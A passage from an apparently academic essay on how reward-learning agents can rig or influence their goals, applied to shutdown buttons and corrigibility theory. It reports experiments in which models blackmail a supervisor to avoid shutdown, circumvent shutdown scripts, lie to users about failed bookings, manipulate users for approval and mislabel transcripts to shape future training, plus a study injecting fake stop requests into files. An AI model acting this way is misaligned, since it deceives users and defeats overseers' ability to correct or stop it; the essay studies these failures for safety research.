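If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and their reward functions average to R_B. If she says "doctor", DB and DD remain, and their reward functions average to R_D. The parent who wasn't asked has no net effect on the average because that parent is equally likely to shift it in either direction.

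So the averages are right, but the individual goals are strange. When both parents favour banking, the "correct" goal gives success as a banker a weight of 3/2 and penalises success as a doctor with a weight of −1/2. These weights add up to 1, but they aren't probabilities, so the goal is a new reward function that neither parent would recognise, rather than a representation of uncertainty about which parent's advice is right. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is certain of R_B under the original process, but under the new one is uncertain between two mixtures that average out to R_B.

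There is more than one way to do this. Armstrong and colleagues note that assigning 2R_B to BB, 2R_D to DD and a reward of zero to the other two environments would work equally well. In that version, nothing the child does matters if its parents disagree, whereas in the table both careers then count equally. The child's observations could never favour one version over the other.

The ghost can avoid these mixtures when there are only two possible verdicts, but not always when there are more. Suppose one action settles the goal as R₁ or R₂ with even odds, another settles it as R₃ or R₄ with even odds, and the two pairs have the same average. This process is unriggable. But a ghost would need an opinion that matched one goal from each pair at once, and no ordinary mixture of the four goals can do that if none of them is a mixture of the other three.

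Sometimes the theorem also needs environments that the child knows to be impossible. In another version of the example, the parents write down their answers before the child chooses. The child sees both answers afterwards, though only the chosen parent's counts, so it can tell which of the four environments it was in. No choice of mixtures works, because BD would have to go with R_B if the child chose the mother and with R_D if it chose the father. Armstrong and colleagues solve this by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one of them, the notes read "banker, doctor" if the child picks the mother and "banker, banker" if it picks the father. Another has these the other way round, so the two cancel in the child's predictions. Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16, so the child gives a probability of three quarters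 to environments in which its choice changes notes that were already written.

### What a diary does to each condition

The equivalence also depends on what the agent can find out. If the child has the prior ξ₂ and can read its mother's diary, it can raise the chance of "banker" from 0.5 to 0.7 by asking whichever parent now seems more likely to say it. Suppose instead that there is a ghost and the child finds the ghost's diary, which is equally likely to point to either career and makes the child 90% sure of the ghost's opinion. The chance of hearing "banker" from either parent is then 0.9 if the diary points to banking and 0.1 if it points to medicine. The diary changes what the child expects to hear but gives it no reason to prefer one parent. Before the child opens the diary, the probability of "banker" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, however it plans to choose a parent.

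Parents who have agreed on a career in advance have the same effect as a ghost. Under ξ₁, the mother's diary is as informative about the father's answer as about her own.

The learning process has to count the diary as evidence. Suppose a child may choose not to ask anyone, and the rule then always treats the two careers as equally likely. After reading a ghost's diary that favours medicine, the child could raise the probability of banking from 0.1 to 0.5 by not asking. The ghost's opinion is still beyond the child's control, but the rule's output no longer depends only on that opinion.

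In the parents example, the two conditions differ only in whether the process must stay unriggable when the child gets new information. Suppose somebody tells the child exactly which environment it is in. If the process is still unriggable, asking either parent must lead to the same career, and η can assign that career to the environment. If this is true of every environment the child thinks possible, the process is uninfluenceable. It isn't true of BD, because a child who knows it is in BD can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

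Some evidence preserves the balance between P(BD) and P(DB). For example, learning that the parents always agree would rule out both BD and DB and turn ξ₂ into ξ₁. But most clues about one person's opinions will upset the balance, and an agent that works with the same people for weeks will pick up many of them. So a process that is unriggable only because the agent's prior happens to be balanced is unlikely to stay unriggable for long.

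## What agents do when the verdict can be pushed

An agent that can influence its goal will do so only if this raises its value, V. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for V, the agent scores each ending by the goals it would have at that ending. It ignores how well the ending serves the goal it would have had if it had acted differently. As a result, it can knowingly choose an action that is worse for every goal it might end up with.

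### Paying for the easier goal

The child with the prior ξ₃ is certain that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career turns out to be right.

| | Child asks the mother | Child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Score by R_D | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child ends up with | R_B | R_D |
| Value | 9 | 1 |

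Asking the father is better by 1 whether the right career is banking or medicine. The child asks the mother anyway, because V is 9 if it becomes a banker and 1 if it becomes a doctor. It would give up any amount of reward below 9 to hear the answer it prefers.

The child doesn't need to be certain of the answers to pay to ask the mother. Under ξ₄, the extra cost lowers the value of asking her from 7.3 to 6.3, which is still more than the 5.5 from asking the father, so the child still pays. Under ξ₁ and ξ₂, the two chances are equal, so the child saves its money and asks the father.

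Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" to another if, from some history onwards, every possible outcome of the first is worse than every possible outcome of the second on every reward function the learning process could return. Their Proposition 6 is that if the process is unriggable, the policy with the highest value never does this.

The proof is short when there are only two goals. Suppose the best policy, π*, did sacrifice reward with certainty to some other policy, π. For each goal, pick a threshold between the best score π* could get and the worst score π could get, and call these thresholds t_B and t_D. Let p be the probability of R_B that the agent expects to end up with. Because the process is unriggable, p is the same under both policies, so

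V(π) > p · t_B + (1 − p) · t_D > V(π*)

and π* wasn't the best policy after all. The argument fails for the child with the prior ξ₃ because p is 1 if it asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father. With thresholds of 9.5 and 0.5, asking the mother falls short of its threshold and asking the father exceeds his, but 9 is still more than 1.

Riggable processes don't always lead to a sure loss. If banking and medicine both gave a reward of 10, the child with the prior ξ₃ would have no reason to prefer either answer and would avoid losing reward by asking the father. Theorem 7 covers such cases by allowing a relabelling, which replaces each reward function with another but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The relabelling must also preserve mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. Armstrong and colleagues prove that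 a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

To build the relabelling, they look for the last point in an episode at which the agent's choice can still change the expected verdict. At that point there are two actions, *a* and *b*, that lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The relabelling gives them these scores, and makes every goal worth zero if the agent does neither:

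| | Agent does *a* | Agent does *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for R₂ | −1 | 0 |

*b* is worth 1 more than *a* under every replacement goal. But the agent does *a*, because *a* leads to R₁ and a value of 1, while *b* leads to R₂ and a value of 0. The table has the same pattern as the one for the child. Relabelling an unriggable process, however, leaves it unriggable, so Proposition 6 still applies.

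The replacement goals are artificial, so the theorem doesn't predict that any particular riggable agent will behave this badly. It does mean that a designer can't show that a riggable process is safe by checking it against a few goals. Whether the agent takes a sure loss depends on which goals are easy, and if the agent learns its goal from people, the designer may not know in advance what they will ask for.

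### Playing chess to lose

Proposition 6 gives fairly weak protection, because it rules out only losses that are certain and that count as losses on every goal. Armstrong and colleagues show how much it still allows, using the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides the agent's side and reward function. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white with the reward function R_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black with the reward function R_black, which is 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can take an action called "inv", which swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays.

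If the agent doesn't take the action, it gets R_white when the coin lands heads. If it does, it gets R_white when the coin lands tails. The probability of R_white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An agent that would score 0.6 by playing properly can score close to 1 by swapping the goals and losing deliberately. The rule was meant to make the agent try to win with whichever side it was given, but the agent always tries to lose instead.

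Unriggability fixes how often the agent should expect each goal, but not which goal it gets in which circumstances. Here the agent gains by pairing each side with the opposite goal. A sure loss on both goals is impossible, because whatever is worse by R_white is better by R_black.

The two-world construction still works for this process, but its worlds are odd. In the world where R_white is the right goal, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the goals alone and tails if it swaps them.

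### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the parents example on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Some money is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope is directly south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

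The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it gets determines its career. Unlike the child in the original example, the agent can also choose not to ask, and the learning process then gives each career a probability of one half.

For comparison, the experimenters trained a second agent. For this agent, the right career is the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. They treated that answer as correct when scoring both agents. The first agent therefore has a nominal score, based on its own learning process, and a true score, based on the mother's answer.

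Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state and updates those estimates with experience. There were 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three beliefs (certainly banker, certainly doctor, or evenly split). The agents acted at random 10% of the time to explore, and had at most ten moves per episode. The experimenters repeated the learning process 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

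| What the agent believes at the start | What the first agent learns to do | Its nominal score | Its true score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely (ξ₂) | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
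| Parents agree, either answer equally likely (ξ₁) | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what its mother would say. The second agent acts on this and goes straight to the money in one move, for 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The first agent walks to the mother and back before taking the money, which takes five moves and leaves 9.5. It does this because its learning process becomes certain of R_B only once she has spoken, and without her answer the money would be worth half as much to it. The trip is a sure loss, since going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 more under either goal.

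When both parents would say "doctor", the first agent avoids asking either of them. Asking even the nearer parent would commit it to R_D and a score of at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, its goal remains an even mixture and the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, however, the money is worth nothing and the agent has only used a move. The process is riggable here even though the parents agree, because not asking changes the expected verdict.

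Under ξ₂ the process is unriggable, and the agent asks its father because he is closer. The round trip and final step take three moves, so it scores 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and then the agent has pursued the wrong career for a true score of −0.3. The four combinations give

(9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45

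The second agent takes five moves to consult the mother and averages 5.0. Ignoring both parents and taking the money would have given a true score of 4.9, so by the mother's standard the first agent does much worse by asking the father than it would have by asking neither parent.

When the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and both agents ask the father and score 5.2.

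Anyone can work out these scores by hand, so the simulation mainly shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies without special prompting. The true scores also depend on the experimenters' choice of the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the first agent's 5.2 under ξ₂ would also have been its true score. The agent can choose between the parents by walking distance because nothing in its original learning process favours either one.

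### Language models trained on approval

Language models don't calculate V, but training can still push them towards policies that score well by changing what people say. Williams and Carroll started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was almost entirely well behaved after its safety training. They trained models on conversations with simulated users that covered therapy, advice about risky actions, political questions and travel bookings. The models learned to manipulate the users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

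The booking conversations come closest to rigging. The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Some trained models said the booking had gone through. Others tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. A model that discourages the trip is replacing a goal it can't achieve with one it can, much like the child who picks the parent with the easier career.

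The other conversations fit the theory less well. A model that encourages someone's drug use to get a thumbs up has the same goal throughout, the thumbs up. It is more like Holtman's agent that drugs its teacher to make the teacher smile.

Williams and Carroll found the behaviour hard to remove. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better overall, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking more often. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

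A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that the result depends a good deal on the set-up. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three adapted versions of these environments. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the researchers measured exploitation by how much worse the models treated those users than the rest. In the therapy conversations, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more when giving advice about risky actions (+0.81) and answering political questions (+0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to features such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and whether the model had to infer which users were exploitable.

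The training method probably matters too. Williams and Carroll trained on the best and worst conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could have a big effect if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. Training can therefore miss a manipulative policy even when that policy has the highest value. Both groups used fairly small models, so their figures may not apply to current commercial models.

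Some evidence comes from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The small group of users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI thinks the feedback signal probably contributed to the problem, but the company had made several other changes at the same time.

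*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave higher than average ratings to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them, for instance by distorting their view of reality. The ratings covered whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, the ratings suggest that training on user approval would sometimes reward the wrong behaviour.

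Models also push people towards a particular answer when told to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, recorded which of two options each of 15 models would recommend to a customer, then instructed the model to promote the other one. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies pushing that option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles as leverage. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the option. The experimenters supplied the goal, so the study doesn't show whether models develop a preferred verdict in training.

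### Models that judge other models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the verdict did affect what a future model would learn. Models had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript it had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of trials. With the same transcripts, the figure fell to 16.7% when the prompt said that developers would train against the "compliant" label instead.

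This looks a lot like rigging, although the goals at stake belong to a later model. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. The experimenters chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and models from other developers mislabelled far fewer of them. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in most trials, usually because it declined to judge.

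### Blackmail to prevent a shutdown

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from a 2025 study led by Aengus Lynch, in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. According to Thorstad, the emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the model had instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and it resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios.

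Models from several developers behaved similarly, but the test left them few alternatives. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better options.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that the blackmail came from a gap in safety training rather than from the agent calculating the value of staying on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that because this training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, a model acting alone with tools fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including fiction about rogue AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A calculation about staying on would not obviously depend on the name.

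Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests, including the blackmail test. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

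Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). In a small replication, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also found that models refused to blackmail anyone under standard prompting. But a zero on a well-known test is only moderately reassuring. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble that test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

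Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which the models had no human to persuade. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through they learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, got around the script in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

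Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Models trying to preserve themselves should have resisted more after being told this, so these models were more likely just trying to finish the maths problems.

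## The shutdown order as a verdict

To apply the two conditions to shutdown, we can treat the button as a very simple learning process. There are two reward functions, R_C for carrying on and R_S for shutting down, and a press selects R_S. Let I(hₙ) be 1 if someone presses the button during the complete history hₙ, and 0 if nobody does. Then

P(R_S | hₙ, ρ) = I(hₙ)
P(R_C | hₙ, ρ) = 1 − I(hₙ)

With only two reward functions, the process is unriggable exactly when, after any given history, the chance of a press is the same under every policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, state this condition for any yes-or-no event, and one event they consider is someone powering the agent off.

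The process is uninfluenceable only if, in each environment the agent thinks possible, the operator either presses the button whatever the agent does or never presses it. This rules out an operator who would press the button after seeing the agent do damage but would otherwise let it work.

The translation fits the model that Soares and colleagues used in 2015. Their agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores the outcome by the programmers' first attempt at an ordinary goal if the button wasn't pressed, and by a function that rewards shutting down if it was. This scoring rule is the value formula V with the learning process above. The entry on utility indifference in Arbital, an online reference work, likewise describes a switch between two goals as the most basic form of learning values from observation.

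In a discussion under Armstrong's post *The best value indifference method (so far)*, a commenter tried to write the shutdown problem as a learning process and got stuck. Armstrong began his answer by supposing that the humans had already decided whether to press the button, so that the agent only had to find out a settled fact. The fit is looser when operators are watching an agent work, because they usually haven't decided yet, and what they decide may depend on what it does.

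### An ordinary button is riggable

Thornley describes the simplest case, which he calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three actions:

- **Prevent**: try to stop the button being pressed. The chance of a press is f.
- **Leave**: leave the button alone. The chance is g, and the humans have full control.
- **Cause**: try to get the button pressed. The chance is h.

These chances are the agent's own estimates, with f < g < h. The action affects only whether a press happens, not what follows a press or the lack of one.

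The three actions lead to three different expected verdicts, so the process is riggable. Unriggability has to hold from every history, so one such state violates it, even if the agent can't affect the button at any other time.

Whether the agent exploits this depends on how much it values the two outcomes. Suppose it values carrying on at 10 and the three chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9.

| Action | Chance of a press | Value if shutdown is worth 4 | Value if shutdown is worth 10 | Value if shutdown is worth 12 |
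|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Leave | 0.3 | 8.2 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 10 | 11.8 |

If shutdown is worth 4, the agent prevents the press, even if it has to give up as much as 1.3 of the 10 it gets for carrying on. If shutdown is worth 12, it tries to bring the press about. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their model and point out that the second can be very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

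The agent has no reason to interfere if shutting down and carrying on are worth exactly the same to it. But the value of carrying on changes as the work goes well or badly, so a designer can't keep the two equal by choosing one fixed reward for shutdown at the start.

### What the First Theorem adds

Unriggability is a condition on probabilities. It leaves open what an agent will do when the probabilities differ, and the table answers that only for agents that maximise an expected score. Thornley's First Theorem covers a wider class. In it, a "lottery" is a set of possible courses of events with the agent's probabilities for them, and the agent must meet six conditions:

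1. **Option Set Independence.** Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It doesn't care whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause, if everything else is the same.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
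5. **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. **Better Chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.

By the theorem, such an agent in a shutdown-influencing state reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably chooses Cause.

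The proof first shows that the choice of action matters only through the chance of a press. If there is a press, what follows is the same under all three actions, apart from the action itself, which the agent doesn't care about. The same is true if there is no press. So the agent is choosing between three mixtures of the same two prospects, and by Better Chances it picks the one with the highest chance of the prospect it prefers.

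The size of the preference doesn't matter, because in this state the agent loses nothing by interfering. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of them.

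The agent may also prevent a shutdown even when it has to sacrifice something to do so. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent gives up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 at the next step. An agent too impatient to make that trade wouldn't be much use for ordinary work either.

A designer can therefore try to make the chances equal, as unriggability does, or to remove the preference. If the chances aren't equal, the agent may still leave the button alone, provided it doesn't care which outcome it gets or breaks one of the other conditions. Thornley sees little hope in breaking most of those conditions. An agent that breaks Backward Induction, for instance, wouldn't think even one step ahead.

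### How an order differs from advice

In the parents example, the verdict is a change in the child's goal, and a designer who dislikes the rule for reaching that verdict can write another. The rule "Do what the mother would have said" works without anyone asking her. A shutdown order, however, is an event in the world, and it is useful only if the agent stops when a real person gives it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that a method that replaces the actual event with what would have happened under a default policy doesn't suit humans who want to use the event for actual control.

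A shutdown order can also arrive when the operator hasn't decided to give one. Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop request in files and query results that models read during command-line tasks, and gave the models no way to check where it came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. But Qwen also failed to comply with genuine requests 47.5% of the time on the same kind of task when it couldn't verify them. When it could check a signature, that figure fell to 11.7%. A designer still has to say whether the verdict is the arrival of an order or the operator's decision to give one, since a signature protects only the order.

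The larger difference is that a shutdown order is a judgment of the agent's own conduct. The mother's view of banking doesn't depend on how the child behaves, but operators press the button because of what they see the agent do. If they are paying attention, a reckless policy should make a press much more likely than a careful one. The chance of a press would be the same under every policy only if they ignored the agent's behaviour, which would make the button useless as a safeguard.

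Some ways of making a button press less likely are therefore welcome. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make sure a new subagent accepts correction. This helps convince the programmers that the agent itself accepts correction, so they are less likely to press the button. Nobody would call this manipulation, even though it takes effort and reduces the chance of shutdown, just as deceiving the programmers might.

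The child's question is settled after one answer, but an operator who hasn't pressed the button by noon may still press it at one o'clock. The verdict "carry on" therefore isn't final until the episode ends, and the agent has something to gain from influencing the operator until then.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that learning processes people can modify at run time are almost certainly riggable. A shutdown button is about the simplest such modification, so the concession covers the case where a ban on interference matters most. People who can change their minds during an episode will respond to what happens in it, and what happens depends partly on the agent.

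Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify while the agent runs. For a button, this could mean keeping f, g and h close together. An agent that makes a press less likely gains the reduction in probability multiplied by the difference in value between carrying on and shutting down. In the table, with shutdown worth 4, that is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Cutting the reduction from 0.2 to 0.01 would lower the gain to 0.06. But if carrying on were worth 1,000 more than shutting down, a reduction of 0.01 would still yield a gain of 10. A small departure from unriggability is therefore reassuring only if the difference in value is also small, and that difference is likely to grow as agents take on more valuable work.

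### Three places to impose the condition

A designer who still wants something like unriggability can try to impose it on the world, on how the agent learns, or on how it chooses actions.

In the world, the aim is to put the button out of the agent's reach, so that f, g and h are equal. Thornley's example of a system already in this position is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not model the possibility of being shut down and has no means of preventing it. For agents with more access, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends preventing the agents from modifying shutdown controls or the records of what each agent has started. When a stopping condition is met, a separate controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks and revoke access.

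Such measures can make the button much harder to disable, but the agent can still influence the operator because it has to report to someone. Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a more capable system may find a way around the barrier. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

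Changing the learner means changing what a press means to it. A press need not simply swap one goal for another. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the agent knows that its estimate of what is worth doing may be wrong. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains, such an agent takes an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its work is harmful, and that the operators would press the button in 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. After a press, the chance of harm is

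0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3

An agent that blocks the shutdown button loses the evidence a shutdown order would provide, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. This reason is only as strong as the agent's trust in the operators. The review warns that the agent may ignore a shutdown command if humans are likely to choose badly.

Thorstad makes a similar argument against relying on the First Theorem. He adds an earlier step in which a human can ask the agent to shut down. A request is a credible warning of disaster, so many agents that would otherwise have prevented the shutdown button from being pressed might now prefer that it is. Agents that care about human preferences would also mind disobeying, which breaks the condition of indifference to manipulation. This is a good reason to expect some agents to behave better after a request, but it offers less protection before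 one, when an agent can still keep the operators from learning anything that would lead them to ask. Armstrong's changes to the learner correct the probabilities it gives to its goals, so that it gains nothing by shifting those probabilities.

A rule on actions lets the chances stay unequal and only forbids the agent from choosing Prevent or Cause. Carey and Everitt (2023) ask for something close to this in *Human Control*. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. For the user to be in control, the chatbot must follow the user's instructions and "not inappropriately influence the human's decision to disengage". The word "inappropriately" allows operators to respond to good and bad conduct, which strict unriggability doesn't.

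Training an agent to follow such a rule is difficult. Thornley notes that an agent punished for blocking a shutdown button may learn only not to block it in that way. It could still build a decoy button, get another agent to do the blocking, or give the operators misleading arguments. Even an agent with a general aversion to interfering with the button might do so if it found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

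The rule also needs a standard for what counts as leaving the button alone. In a shutdown-influencing state, one of the three actions is defined as Leave. An agent that has to write a progress report may have no such action, because any report it could send, even a blank one, may change the operator's mind.

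## Two repairs and what they do to a shutdown order

A default policy can supply that standard. It is a fixed way for the agent to behave, such as staying idle or following a set routine, against which a designer can measure the agent's influence on the operator. Armstrong and colleagues use one in both of their methods for repairing a riggable learning process. The first replaces the human's actual verdict with the one they would have given under the default policy. The second keeps the actual verdict but adjusts how much it counts, so that the agent can't shift the average.

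### The order the operator would have given

Armstrong and colleagues explain the first method with an envelope. Suppose the designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This process is uninfluenceable because the reward has already been written. If they instead tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable because the agent can write the reward itself. The process is uninfluenceable again if the designers specify the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour had they never turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own message about what would otherwise have been there.

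The general method works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π and assigns to each environment the goal that ρ would deliver if the agent followed π there:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The sum runs over complete histories. The policy the agent actually follows doesn't appear in the formula, so η_π maps environments to goals, as uninfluenceability requires. The second agent in the gridworld experiment learned this way, with "walk straight to the mother" as its default policy.

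Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the idea to a robot at a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are too young to drink, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. At the door, the robot gives each person a wristband, refuses them one, or asks for ID. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human will check and correct any mistake. The robot loses a point for each corrected mistake and each time it asks for ID. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without one. It earns the most by giving everybody a wristband, at 0.99 points per person. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50.

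The repair takes "always ask for ID" as the default policy. The robot now scores a drink by whether the customer *would* have a wristband if asked for ID, which is equivalent to whether the customer is an adult. So it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. The default policy itself would perform poorly, with an average score of −1, but the robot doesn't have to follow it.

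The robot also stops treating a wristband as permission to serve. This does no harm, because the wristband was only a sign of age. But the designers want the press of a shutdown button to itself stop the agent.

Suppose the agent starts by putting the chance of a press under the default policy at 0.2, and each environment settles whether that press would happen. If the agent follows the default policy, it obeys the button, since the press it sees is the one that counts. But suppose it does something else, which raises the chance of a press to 0.5. Operators who would have pressed anyway still do, and the extra presses come from operators who would otherwise have let it work. After a press, the probability that shutting down is the right goal is only

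0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The operator's actual press of the shutdown button is now only evidence about whether the operator would have pressed it in a hypothetical situation. An agent that already knows what the operator would have done learns nothing from the press. If it is sure the operator would have let it carry on, it can ignore every shutdown order it receives.

This is most dangerous when something goes wrong because the agent departed from its default policy. Suppose the default is to stay idle, but the agent frees up storage in a way that also deletes a company's backups. The operator sees the damage and presses the button. An idle agent would have deleted nothing, so the operator would have had no reason to press it, and the hypothetical decision is still to let the agent carry on. A default policy closer to normal work would bring more faults into the hypothetical decision, but it would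 still leave out those caused by departing from the default. Such departures can't be ruled out entirely, because an agent that always followed its default policy would have no use for a goal.

The agent may also be unable to check its beliefs about the hypothetical. Suppose a child's default policy is to ask the mother, but it asks the father instead and hears "doctor". Under ξ₂, the mother would still have been equally likely to give either answer, but if a ghost answers for both parents, she would certainly have said "doctor". The child can't tell which case it is in. An agent's belief about what its operator would have done likewise rests on an assumption it may be unable to check.

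*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses a related baseline, where an AI judges its work by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. Such an AI does not try to help people improve their preferences, and it may still have a reason to change them for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. He would keep the dream if left alone, so the AI urges him to become a poet and to remain one. He hates being a poet, but his complaints don't count because he would never have made them if the AI had left him alone. An operator who objects to what an agent has actually done is in much the same position.

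### Keeping the actual button

For cases where humans need control in the actual world, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend what they call a causal counterfactual. At the concert venue, a customer's drinks would count towards the robot's score only if a human randomly checks that customer's ID, so the robot behaves as though a human will check everyone. Because it can't affect who gets checked, it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

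For a shutdown button, the designers have to create the random cases. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a hidden mechanism that rolls a three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε, the mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise it does nothing, and the button works normally. The agent's score is

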